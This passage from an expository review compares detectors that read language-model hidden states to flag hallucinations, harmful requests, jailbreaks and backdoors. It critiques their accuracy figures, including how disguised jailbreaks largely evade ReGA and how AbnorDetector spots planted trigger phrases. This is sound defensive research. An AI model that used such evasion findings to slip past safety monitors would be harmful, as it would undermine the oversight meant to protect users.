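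Sparse data may also explain why PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov version detected hallucinations better than its plain Markov version in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. They credit the extra layer of unobserved states, but the hidden Markov version also has much less to estimate from the labelled data. It needs only the frequency of each of 100 unobserved states under each verdict. Zhu and colleagues attribute both versions' advantage over single-token detectors to temporal information. But the hidden Markov version ignores order when it scores an answer, so its advantage could come from using every token.

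To test whether transitions drive hallucinations and the detector uses them, one could shuffle the order of the abstract states in each trace, refit the models and score the answers again. If both are true, the detector's accuracy should fall. Neither team reports such a test.

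## How accurate the Markov-chain detectors were

Song and colleagues tested LUNA on three open models from 2023: Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct, a version of Llama2 built for programming. The first two have about 7 billion parameters and the third has about 13 billion. All three are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

### Ten tasks and 180 settings

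The experiment used seven datasets. For out-of-distribution inputs, Song and colleagues took 873 sentences from film reviews and 8,730 restyled versions. For adversarial inputs, they took 11,484 texts from AdvGLUE++, which covers five ways of attacking a text by changing its words. In both cases, the label records only whether someone had altered the input, not whether the model answered wrongly.

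The other five datasets concern hallucination, so the labels apply to the model's answers. The GPT-3 judge labelled the answers to TruthfulQA, and automatic tests labelled the programs for HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (399 problems). For the last two datasets, TL-CodeSum and CodeSearchNet, the model describes what a piece of Java code does. GPT-3.5 compared each description with a reference description and marked it true if it was accurate and relevant.

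Song and colleagues ran CodeLlama on the four programming datasets and both Alpaca and Llama2 on the other three, for a total of ten tasks. For each task, they tried 180 settings, varying the number of dimensions, the way of dividing the space and the number of regions. Of these, 45 used a plain Markov chain and 135 added a hidden Markov model.

| Task | Model | Best AUROC | Median AUROC | Settings with a significant difference |
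|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Alpaca | 0.65 | 0.53 | 51% |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Llama2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 50% |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca | 0.83 | 0.56 | 51% |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 51% |
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca | 0.71 | 0.69 | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 33% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 0.90 | 0.69 | 64% |
| MBPP | CodeLlama | 0.73 | 0.67 | 49% |
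| CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama | 0.70 | 0.66 | 36% |
| TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama | 0.74 | 0.72 | 35% |

On HumanEval, the detector ranked a failing program as more suspicious than a working one nine times out of ten with the best setting and about seven times out of ten with the median setting. The gap was wider for adversarial inputs on Alpaca, where this probability was 0.83 with the best setting and 0.56, little better than chance, with the median one.

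Song and colleagues attribute the poor out-of-distribution results on Alpaca to how little the sentences differ from the originals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best setting reached 0.85 on Llama2 with the same sentences.

### How much depends on the setting

The AUROC figures leave out many of the 180 settings. Song and colleagues first compared the transition probabilities in normal and abnormal cases using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. They reported AUROC statistics only for the settings that showed a significant difference, which were between 20 and 64 per cent of the total. The median of 0.69 for Alpaca on TruthfulQA is therefore based on about 36 settings, and the paper gives no figure for the other 144.

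The medians for altered inputs would probably have been lower if the table had included the missing settings, because the detector scores those inputs by average transition probability, the same quantity used in the test. The effect on the hallucination figures is harder to guess, because LUNA's truthfulness score doesn't use transition probabilities, so a setting can fail the test and still detect false answers. TL-CodeSum has the highest median in the table, although it was the one dataset where Song and colleagues saw little difference between the plotted transition probabilities of normal and abnormal cases. This suggests that the regions a model visited were a better guide to the truth of its answers than its moves between regions were.

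Passing the significance test doesn't make a setting useful, because even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough transitions to compare. For altered inputs, the worst setting that passed had an AUROC of 0.50 on both models, which is no better than guessing.

Another problem with the best figures is that each is the highest of many. On HumanEval, the table covers about 115 settings. The five best scored between 0.88 and 0.90, but the standard deviation across all the settings was only 0.04. Those five account for nearly all of that spread, so most of the others must have scored very close to 0.69. An operator who could not recognise the good settings in advance would probably choose one of the weaker ones.

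Chance also tends to inflate the highest of many scores. Suppose that all 115 settings had a true AUROC of 0.69 and that each score had an independent random error of 0.04, roughly what testing on 164 problems would produce. The highest score would then be about 0.79 on average. The real errors are correlated because every setting was tested on the same problems, so the true effect is smaller. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the score of 0.90, but it may account for part of it. Researchers usually address this by choosing the setting on one set of labelled cases and reporting its score on another, but Song and colleagues do not report such a test.

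Small changes to the settings can change the score a lot. For adversarial inputs on Llama2, the best setting scored 0.80 and the next best 0.72. Three of the top five settings used the same grid, with five dimensions and about 760,000 cells, and scored 0.80, 0.72 and 0.71. These three can differ only in the length of the sliding window.

The paper also lists this grid among its recommended settings, but with a score of 0.85. The lower figure is probably correct, since the summary statistics give 0.80 as the maximum for the task. Elsewhere, a table gives a rank correlation of −1.23, although rank correlations can't go below −1. These errors don't change the overall findings, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a few hundredths.

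On both models, the five best settings for detecting adversarial inputs all used grids, while the best settings for hallucination included both grids and clusters. In a follow-up study, Song and colleagues varied one choice at a time. Accuracy was poor with a single dimension but showed no clear trend between 10 dimensions and the model's full several thousand. This partly answers the worry that compressing the hidden states discards information about truth, at least information that these chains can use. Accuracy peaked at around 1,000 regions with clusters. With grids, it rose as the cells became smaller and then fell abruptly to 0.5, presumably because new hidden states hardly ever landed in a cell that the reference data had occupied.

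### Choosing a setting in advance

Song and colleagues suggest a way to choose among the 180 settings. They calculated their twelve quality measures for every chain and checked which ones rose and fell with the AUROC. Semantics preciseness, which measures how well the values attached to the regions agree with the true values for new cases, matched it most closely, with a correlation between 0.81 and 1.00 on all ten tasks. They advise users to identify the measures that correlate well with the AUROC and rank the settings by those measures.

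For hallucination, they ranked settings by preciseness and three other measures. The top-ranked setting matched the best known AUROC on all four programming datasets. For Llama2 on TruthfulQA, it scored 0.65, while the five best settings scored 0.68 or 0.69. For adversarial inputs on Alpaca, the recommended setting scored 0.75, well below the best score of 0.83.

Whether this helps an operator depends on what the measures require. The formula for preciseness is

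$$\text{mean}\left\{\theta(\tau)-\mathbb{E}[\bar{\theta}(\bar{\tau})]\right\},$$

where $\theta(\tau)$ is the true value for a new trace $\tau$, and $\bar{\theta}(\bar{\tau})$ is the value that the chain assigns to the corresponding abstract trace. For hallucination, the true value is the label that says whether the answer was true. An operator without labels for the new answers therefore can't calculate preciseness, and one who has the labels could calculate the AUROC directly. The high correlations are also less surprising in this light, because both numbers come from comparing the chain's values with the same labels.

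Perplexity has the same limitation. It usually measures how unexpected a text is, which requires no labels, but Song and colleagues use the difference in perplexity between normal and abnormal data, which does. The correlation between this difference and the AUROC ranged from −0.08 to 0.90. Some other measures, such as coverage, need no labels but predicted the AUROC poorly. The correlation for coverage ranged from −0.33 to 0.42, so better coverage went with better detection on some tasks and worse detection on others.

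Choosing a setting for LUNA therefore requires a labelled sample from the task. Getting one takes little work for programming, where tests can label the answers automatically, or for altered inputs, which an operator can make from ordinary texts. It takes more work for open questions, where somebody has to check the facts.

### PoLLMgraph with 82 labelled answers

The strongest argument for PoLLMgraph is that it needs little labelled data. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four 13-billion-parameter models from 2023 (Llama, Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama2), using TruthfulQA and the 10,000-question question-answering part of HaluEval. As in LUNA's tests, a version of GPT-3 judged which answers were hallucinations.

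They compared both versions of PoLLMgraph with five existing detectors. Three were classifiers that use the last token's hidden state, and two used the model's output, either by comparing several sampled answers or by measuring the uncertainty in the token probabilities. The ranges below cover the four models and, for PoLLMgraph, both ways of dividing the space.

| Detector | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on HaluEval |
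|---|---|---|
| PoLLMgraph, hidden Markov model | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |
| PoLLMgraph, plain Markov chains | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Classifiers on the last token | 0.59–0.67 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Methods using the output | 0.52–0.65 | 0.55–0.67 |

The hidden Markov version scored highest for every model on both datasets. Its lead was large on TruthfulQA and smaller on HaluEval, where it beat the best existing detector by 0.05 to 0.11. The plain Markov chains did not always beat the classifiers.

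In the main comparison on TruthfulQA, PoLLMgraph and the classifiers learned from the same 82 labelled answers, 10 per cent of the data. On Alpaca, PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov version reached 0.85, while the best classifier reached 0.67. When Zhu and colleagues increased the labelled share to 75 per cent, PoLLMgraph rose only to 0.89, while two of the classifiers rose to 0.84. Most of PoLLMgraph's advantage therefore comes from needing few labelled answers, which matters if people have to check each answer by hand.

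The table also leaves out a stronger existing detector that Zhu and colleagues tried. In an appendix, they report that reverse validation, which needs only the text, scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on TruthfulQA with the same four models, about as well as PoLLMgraph's plain Markov chains. PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov version still scored at least 0.12 higher than reverse validation.

Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the labelled answers covered the subjects it would meet later. TruthfulQA sorts its questions into 38 categories, such as health, law and misquotations. Zhu and colleagues restricted the labelled answers to some of these categories and tested the hidden Markov version on all of them:

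| Share of categories covered | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.71–0.74 |
| 50% | 0.72–0.76 |
| 90% | 0.77–0.84 |
| 100% | 0.83–0.88 |

Leaving out a tenth of the categories lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.08, even though most of the test questions still came from categories represented in the labelled answers. In a stricter test, the labelled answers came from categories defined by subject, such as law, and the test questions came from other categories, such as misquotations or the paranormal. The AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.75. When the labelled answers came from HaluEval and the test questions from TruthfulQA, it was between 0.74 and 0.77 on the two models tested. With the datasets swapped, it was between 0.64 and 0.72.

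PoLLMgraph still usually beat the classifiers under these conditions. But users of a general chatbot ask about far more subjects than 82 labelled answers can cover, so PoLLMgraph's AUROC in practice would probably be closer to 0.7 to 0.75 than to 0.88.

### The conflict over hidden Markov models

The two papers reached opposite results on whether plain Markov chains or hidden Markov models work better. On every task in LUNA's tests, plain chains had the higher average and took all of the top five places, even though three quarters of the settings used a hidden Markov model. In PoLLMgraph's main comparison, the hidden Markov version did better every time.

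The settings were too similar to explain this difference. PoLLMgraph's defaults were close to one of the combinations Song and colleagues tried, and both teams used TruthfulQA with a version of GPT-3 as the judge. Derui Zhu and Lei Ma worked on both papers.

Song and colleagues suspect that the hidden Markov model loses detail because it adds a second layer of abstraction to regions that are already a simplification. Zhu and colleagues credit the same layer with capturing varied causes of hallucination that the regions alone would miss, but neither explanation accounts for the other team's result.

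Much of the conflict between the hallucination results may come from the methods' names. The two winners, LUNA's plain chain and PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov version, work similarly because both score an answer by the regions it visits. PoLLMgraph's plain version, which did worse, relies on transition counts that are very sparse with only 82 labelled answers.

This interpretation doesn't apply to the detection of altered inputs, where LUNA's best-performing chains did score transitions. Song and colleagues may well be right about lost detail in that case, because an unfamiliar input produces rare transitions, and a hidden Markov model that groups similar regions together would tend to obscure them.

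A large gap in accuracy also remains on TruthfulQA, where LUNA's best setting reached 0.71 and PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov version never scored below 0.83. PoLLMgraph used larger models and a separately trained judge. Its hidden Markov version also adds up the weights of the regions, so its total tends to grow with the length of the answer, whereas LUNA takes an average. If false answers were typically longer or shorter than true ones, PoLLMgraph could benefit from that difference and LUNA could not.

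The tests across datasets suggest another possible cause. The hidden Markov version with clustered regions beat the plain version by 0.12 on Alpaca and 0.15 on Llama2 when the labelled answers came from TruthfulQA itself, but by only 0.03 on both models when they came from HaluEval. The lead shrank mainly because the hidden Markov version lost accuracy, while the plain version hardly changed. Part of the hidden Markov version's advantage therefore came from labelled answers that resembled the test questions. If some regions correspond to particular subjects, and a model makes more errors on some subjects than on others, a detector could score well by identifying an answer's subject, even if it couldn't tell true answers from false ones. Applying both teams' scoring rules to the same traces, with the answers grouped by subject and length, would show how much each of these factors contributes.

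### ReGA's smaller chain for harmful content

Wei and colleagues built ReGA only for harmful content, so their results can't answer the question about hallucination, but they provide a clearer test of whether transitions help.

ReGA learns from 256 harmless and 64 harmful requests, each with and without an answer. By default it uses 8 dimensions and 32 regions. A region's value is the share of texts in it that are harmless. Wei and colleagues count transitions only in the harmless texts, so a low transition probability indicates a move that is unusual for harmless content. ReGA then adds the values of the last three states and the probabilities of the two transitions between them. This combines the two kinds of score that LUNA uses separately for truthfulness and robustness.

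One ReGA example, which uses the last five states, is a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The first three states are in a region with a value of 0.92 and the last two are in a region with a value of 0.12, so the states add 3.0 to the score. Transitions within the safer region have a probability of 0.88, but the move to the other region has a probability of only 0.01, and the transitions together add 1.8. The total of 4.8 is below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA rejects the request. A request for three tips on staying healthy scores 6.5 and passes.

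On new texts from the same two collections, the average AUROC across six open models of about 7 billion parameters was 0.975 for requests and 0.985 for requests with answers. Wei and colleagues also tested the state values and the transitions separately on requests. The state values alone gave 0.920 and the transitions alone gave 0.865, compared with 0.975 for the two together. This is better evidence that transitions are useful than either LUNA or PoLLMgraph provides.

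Tests on other collections reduce the concern that ReGA partly responds to style differences between the two collections it learned from. With the threshold that was most accurate on its training examples, ReGA accepted 97 per cent of harmless inputs and caught 87 per cent of harmful ones.

Wei and colleagues also built a general-purpose chain modelled on LUNA for comparison. It caught 21 per cent of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection, while ReGA caught 81 per cent. Specialising probably helps, but the comparison may exaggerate how much, because Wei and colleagues report accuracy at chosen thresholds and give no AUROC. For Llama-2, the general chain caught none of the harmful requests and passed 97 per cent of ordinary conversations. A badly placed threshold could produce that result even if the chain ranked the texts fairly well.

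ReGA was much weaker when harmful requests were disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Wei and colleagues tested it on requests with misspellings, technical jargon or appeals to authority, and on a collection of more elaborate disguises called WildJailbreak, which includes a request for advice on human trafficking framed as a simulation game. With the same kind of threshold, ReGA caught 35 per cent of the disguised requests on average, and only 14 per cent of those from WildJailbreak. Wei and colleagues describe this as useful protection, but ReGA still missed about two thirds of the disguised requests.

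## Classifiers trained on the model's activations

LUNA and PoLLMgraph sort hidden states into regions before they use any labels. Other methods train a classifier directly on the hidden states. If normal and abnormal cases lie in different parts of the hidden-state space, ordinary training can find the boundary between them without modelling how one state follows another.

A classifier trained with labels can use a small difference between true and false answers that principal component analysis might discard. It can also give different scores to neighbouring hidden states that a Markov chain would treat alike because they fall in the same region. A classifier that uses a single hidden state ignores the order of the states, but the most accurate Markov-chain detectors of hallucination also made little use of that order.

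### SAPLMA and the linear probe

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early detector of this kind, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They argue that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because the sentence's truth affects what text is likely to follow. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" may well go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets.

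According to Azaria and Mitchell, a model with such a record still writes false sentences partly because it commits to one token at a time. When they gave GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. "Smallest" is a plausible word there because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. An error of this kind might show up in the hidden states only after the model has written it.

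Azaria and Mitchell tested the idea on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics. For most topics, they made the false statements by swapping in a value from elsewhere in a table, so hydrogen might get an atomic number of 34. They fed the statements to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama2-7b, and recorded the hidden states at five layers. For each layer, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes this procedure as a way to make SAPLMA independent of specific topics.

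With OPT-6.7b, the 20th of the 32 layers gave the best average accuracy, 71 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The last layer gave 64 per cent, perhaps because it mainly predicts the next token. Accuracy at the 20th layer ranged from 61 per cent for animals to 81 per cent for cities and companies. With Llama2-7b, average accuracy was 83 per cent. When Azaria and Mitchell trained the same network on representations from BERT, an older language model, its accuracy was only 54 per cent, so the wording of the statements probably doesn't explain SAPLMA's results. The swapped values may still have helped, because they create word combinations that are rare in ordinary text. If SAPLMA partly detects unfamiliar combinations, it would do worse on popular misconceptions.

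Researchers call a small classifier trained on hidden states a probe. The simplest is the linear probe, which Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use as a baseline. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $u$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of hallucination:

$$\hat p=\sigma(w^{\top}u+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

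Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. The hidden state (1, 0.5) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while (−0.5, 0.2) gives −1.2 and 0.23. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the hidden states with that total form a flat boundary, whereas SAPLMA's network can learn a curved boundary. The same formula also works for other targets. For example, some researchers train linear probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

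For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable values and SAPLMA's network has about 1.1 million. Having so many is a disadvantage when labels are scarce. With only 82 labelled answers, a linear probe has far more weights than answers, so it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training answers is then weak evidence that the probe will work on new ones. This may be one reason PoLLMgraph beat the classifiers so clearly in Zhu and colleagues' main tests.

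### AbnorDetector

SAPLMA covers one criterion and uses one layer at a time. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AbnorDetector, which uses many layers and applies the same procedure to hallucinations, jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that a particular input phrase later triggers.

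Zhou and colleagues compared hidden states from the last block of Llama-2-7b-chat. The average distance between a normal input and a jailbreak was 0.333, twice the average distance between two normal inputs. They then counted active neurons, meaning values in a layer's output above a fixed threshold, and found that jailbreaks changed the count sharply in some layers and hardly at all in others. They therefore select layers before training a classifier.

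To do this, they average a layer's activations over normal examples to get a vector $F_i^{N}$, and over abnormal examples to get $F_i^{Abn}$. They compare the two with cosine similarity:

$$S_i=\frac{F_i^{N}\cdot F_i^{Abn}}{\lVert F_i^{N}\rVert\,\lVert F_i^{Abn}\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zhou and colleagues rank the attention layers and the feed-forward layers separately and keep a fixed share of each, starting with the lowest similarity.

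This ranking can pick the wrong layers because it doesn't account for how much individual cases vary around the averages. Suppose the averages in one layer are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and individual cases differ from them by about 0.1. The two groups are easy to separate, but their averages have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In another layer, the averages are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and individual cases differ from them by about 5. The ranking would favour this layer because the similarity is 0, even though the groups overlap almost completely. Zhou and colleagues don't compare their selection with layers picked at random, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributes.

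AbnorDetector comes in two versions. The full version gives the classifier the activation values themselves, taken at the last token of the input. With a quarter of the layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, that means 16 layers and 65,536 numbers. The lite version uses only the number of active neurons in each chosen layer:

$$N_i(x)=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\{a_{i,j}(x)>\theta\},$$

where $a_{i,j}(x)$ is the value of neuron $j$ in layer $i$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, 0.2 for this model. A layer with the values 0.5, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.3 has a count of 2. Half of the layers yield just 32 counts, which preserve nothing about which neurons were active.

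In both versions the classifier is a five-layer network, counting its input and output layers. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of failure. They tested the method on four models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-7b-it, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy across the models, except for the full version on hallucinations, where it gives the range.

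| Kind of failure | Lite, half of the layers | Full, a quarter of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 97.43% | 99.5% |
| Hallucinations | 82.69% | 88.17–91.88% |
| Backdoors | 91.96% | 99.8% |

The lite column contains the averages that Zhou and colleagues put forward as their main results.

For jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on 400 ordinary requests and 400 attacks, 100 from each of four collections. They tested it on 100 new examples from each of the same five sources. GradSafe, an existing detector that uses a model's gradients, averaged 65.8 per cent and caught none of the attacks in one collection. The comparison favours AbnorDetector, which was trained on examples of every type of attack in the test, whereas GradSafe was run with its original set-up. The attacks in the collection that GradSafe missed also share a fixed template, which a trained classifier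 can learn to recognise.

A similar reservation applies to backdoors. Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on 800 inputs with a trigger phrase and 800 without, then tested it on 200 of each. The test used the same two phrases as the training data, and an operator who knew them could find them with a text search. The existing method, ONION, does not require the phrase in advance. It deletes suspicious words from the input, and at its strictest setting removed 87 per cent of the triggers, along with 22 per cent of the words on average.

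The hallucination test used 400 questions from each of four datasets for training and 100 from each for testing. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one, both supplied by the dataset. AbnorDetector was therefore tested on errors given to the models. Errors that a model generates itself may leave different traces in its hidden states.

Accuracy varied greatly between the datasets. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the lite version reached 99.5 per cent on Drowzee, a set of questions built from sources such as Wikipedia, and 92.8 per cent on HaluEval. On TruthfulQA it reached 50.8 per cent, no better than guessing. The full version averaged 67.96 per cent on TruthfulQA across the four models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that accuracy was higher on Drowzee and HaluEval because they provide background information with each question, which a false answer then contradicts.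 If so, AbnorDetector is good at detecting answers that contradict a supplied source, but much worse at detecting false answers when the model has to rely on its training.

The other hallucination detector in the test was Lynx, a language model that other researchers trained to check answers. It scored 92.2 per cent on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 86.1 per cent on HaluEval, but only 71.3 per cent on Drowzee.

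AbnorDetector adds little to the model's running time. Llama-2-7b-chat took 52.9 seconds to process 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, and the lite version of the detector, using half of the model's layers, added about 6 seconds, or 11.6 per cent. Copying the hidden states took most of that time, and the classifier itself took only 0.04 seconds. With a quarter of the layers, the extra time fell to about 6 per cent, and for the 70-billion-parameter model it was below 2 per cent in every configuration. The detector can flag jailbreaks and backdoors before the model starts to write, but it can only check for hallucinations once there is an answer.

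### Prompt Embedding Probes

Mrykhin and Malykh try to make a model's hidden states more informative for a linear probe, whereas a plain probe uses those states as they are. Their method, Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP), inserts a few extra vectors into the model's input, usually before the text. These vectors act like extra words in a prompt, although they need not match any real words, and they influence the hidden states of later tokens through self-attention. Training adjusts the vectors together with the probe's weights to make right and wrong answers easier to separate, and leaves the language model unchanged.

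With $M$ extra vectors and hidden states of $d$ numbers, PEP has $Md+d+1$ adjustable values. For five vectors and 4,096 numbers per state, this is 24,577, six times as many as a plain linear probe but far fewer than SAPLMA's network. The extra vectors would also affect what the model writes, so an operator who wanted to leave the answers unchanged would have to run the model again to get PEP's prediction. A plain probe can use the hidden states from the original run.

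Mrykhin and Malykh tested PEP on answers generated by three sizes of Qwen3. They used short factual questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA), with about 6,500 to 10,000 training examples for each. The table shows the linear probe's AUROC, then PEP's.

| Dataset | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.755 → 0.868 |
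| GSM8K | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.704 → 0.783 |
| MedQA | 0.514 → 0.519 | 0.700 → 0.734 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

PEP did better in all nine cases, although the difference for the smallest model on MedQA could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, the linear probe did slightly worse as the models grew, while PEP improved. This suggests that the larger models' hidden states contain information about errors that a linear probe on the original states misses. But Mrykhin and Malykh did not test a more flexible classifier, such as SAPLMA's network, on the same states. Some of PEP's advantage might therefore come from having more trainable parameters, and a non-linear probe that needs less compute might provide part of the same improvement.

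They also tested a version that makes its prediction before the model writes anything. In eight of the nine cases, it still beat a linear probe that had access to the finished answer. An early prediction could let an operator look up the facts or withhold the question from the model. But the prediction can't depend on what the answer says, so if a model answers the same question twice and gets it right only once, both answers get the same score. The early version estimates how likely the model is to fail on a question, and a later check would have to determine whether it did.

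Training PEP takes much longer than fitting a linear probe to stored hidden states, because every adjustment requires another pass through the language model. Mrykhin and Malykh took about 85 minutes on one GPU to train PEP for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for the largest model on GSM8K. These results apply to questions like those in the training data, and both PEP and the linear probe did poorly on a dataset that neither was trained on.

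### Measuring spread with the D-Score

SAPLMA, AbnorDetector and PEP all learn from labelled examples which activations indicate failure. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, propose a measure that involves no trained classifier. They take the hidden states of all $T$ tokens in a text from a single layer and arrange them as the columns of a matrix. They then compute its singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how far the hidden states extend along a series of perpendicular directions, from the strongest to the weakest. The D-Score is the number of directions whose singular value is at least $1/\tau$ of the largest:

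$$D_\tau(x)=\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\left\{\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i}\le\tau\right\}.$$

With $\tau=5$ and singular values of 100, 40, 25, 8 and 2, the cut-off is 20 and the D-Score is 3. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Raimondi and colleagues expect hallucinated text to score higher. They suggest that when a claim conflicts with what the model has learned, the hidden states may represent both the claim and some counter-evidence or uncertainty, and so spread over more directions. They prove that if the conflict adds $q$ directions perpendicular to the existing ones, each strong enough to pass the cut-off but no stronger than the leading direction, the score rises by at least $q$. In the example, a conflict with singular values of 30 and 10 would raise the score from 3 to 4. The proof assumes that the conflict adds such directions, so only experiments can show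 whether hallucinations have this effect. If a model has learned a falsehood as fact, there may be no conflict to detect.

The D-Score and a linear probe use almost opposite information. A probe depends on the direction of a hidden state, while the D-Score stays the same if all the hidden states are rotated together. Raimondi and colleagues describe the hidden states as a trajectory, but the score depends only on how widely they spread. It doesn't depend on the order in which the model produced them, because it is computed from the singular values of a matrix whose columns are the hidden states, and rearranging the columns doesn't change those values.

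Raimondi and colleagues tested the D-Score on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. On FAVA-Annotation, a collection of model-written texts with labelled factual errors, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.67. On summaries from RAGTruth, where the text has to agree with a supplied source, it was between 0.57 and 0.62. Hidden Score, an earlier measure based on the same kind of singular values, reached 0.57 to 0.58 on FAVA and 0.52 to 0.55 on RAGTruth. At a threshold that falsely flagged about 5 per cent of sound texts, the D-Score caught at most 18 per cent of the hallucinated ones. These results are weak, even though they come from the best-performing layer for each model. In a separate analysis with Llama-3-8B, scores were similar across many nearby layers and values of $\tau$, so the choice of layer probably didn't inflate the figures much.

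Text length may account for some of what the D-Score detects. A text of $T$ tokens can't score more than $T$, and a long text on several subjects is likely to spread over more directions than a short one. A text is labelled as hallucinated if it contains even one error, and longer texts have more room for errors. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length could affect the score and recommend grouping texts by length and testing each group separately. They also say they still need to compare the D-Score with trained probes.

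They attribute many of its mistakes to models that don't recognise a false claim. To test this, they asked each model directly whether a text was hallucinated and removed the hallucinated texts it missed. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but only 118 texts remained. With Vicuna it rose by less than 0.02, and with Llama-2 it didn't improve. The explanation may be right for Llama-3-8B, but the results for the other two models give it little support.

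### LUNA's claim to surpass SAPLMA

Song and colleagues state in their discussion that LUNA surpasses SAPLMA. They base this on the range of tasks LUNA covers and its ability to assess an answer word by word. They did not run the two detectors on the same data, and they acknowledge that a direct comparison is difficult.

Azaria and Mitchell tested only statements that are plainly true or false, while Song and colleagues also tested LUNA on altered inputs and programming tasks. LUNA's wider coverage reflects a difference between the experiments more than between the methods. AbnorDetector extends classifiers to jailbreaks and backdoors by training on different labels, and LUNA likewise needs a new chain for each criterion. LUNA has an advantage with altered inputs because its transition scores require only examples of normal text, whereas a classifier like SAPLMA also needs abnormal examples.

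The argument about word-by-word use is weaker, because SAPLMA's network needs only a hidden state, and the model produces one at every token. Song and colleagues write that SAPLMA analyses the hidden states only after the model has finished its output. But Azaria and Mitchell point out that the network requires so little computation that it can run alongside the model, and they propose marking a false statement once the model has written it. According to Mrykhin and Malykh, Obeso and colleagues (2025) later studied linear probes that detect hallucinations in individual entities, such as names, in real time.

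It is unclear how accurate SAPLMA would be in the middle of a sentence, since Azaria and Mitchell trained it on complete statements. The same is true of LUNA, which computes its hallucination scores from whole answers.

The closest available comparison is Zhu and colleagues' test of PoLLMgraph against classifiers that, like SAPLMA, work directly on hidden states. PoLLMgraph did better, but most of its lead disappeared once the classifiers had more labelled answers. The result is also poor evidence for LUNA, which uses a different scoring rule.

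## Judging the answer by confidence, repeated sampling and outside evidence

Other detectors don't need access to the model's hidden states, so they can run on closed models. They use the text, sometimes its token probabilities, and as many additional answers as the user will pay for. The text is also what needs to be judged, because a nurse or a lawyer acts on its claims, which are true or false regardless of what happened inside the model.

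Most of these detectors also need no labelled answers. PoLLMgraph lost accuracy when its labelled answers covered different subjects from the questions it was checking. A rule such as "distrust an answer that changes when the question is repeated" avoids this problem because it isn't trained on labelled answers from any subject.

Zhu and colleagues trace hallucinations to a model's internal states and argue that relying on outputs alone has proved inadequate. Even if hallucinations do originate there, they could still leave visible signs in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), adding hidden states to a combination of several output signals improved the result only slightly.

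### Token probabilities

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the reasoning with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi is likely to appear often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely, and the one generated may well be false.

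For a sentence of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_J$, they compute two scores:

$$\text{Avg}=-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\ln p_j,\qquad \text{Max}=\max_j\,(-\ln p_j).$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.9, their negative log probabilities have an average of 0.83 and a maximum of 3.0. Averaging dilutes the effect of the one improbable word, perhaps an invented date, while the maximum preserves it. A third option is the entropy at each token, $-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)$, where the sum runs over every token $w$ that could have come next. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

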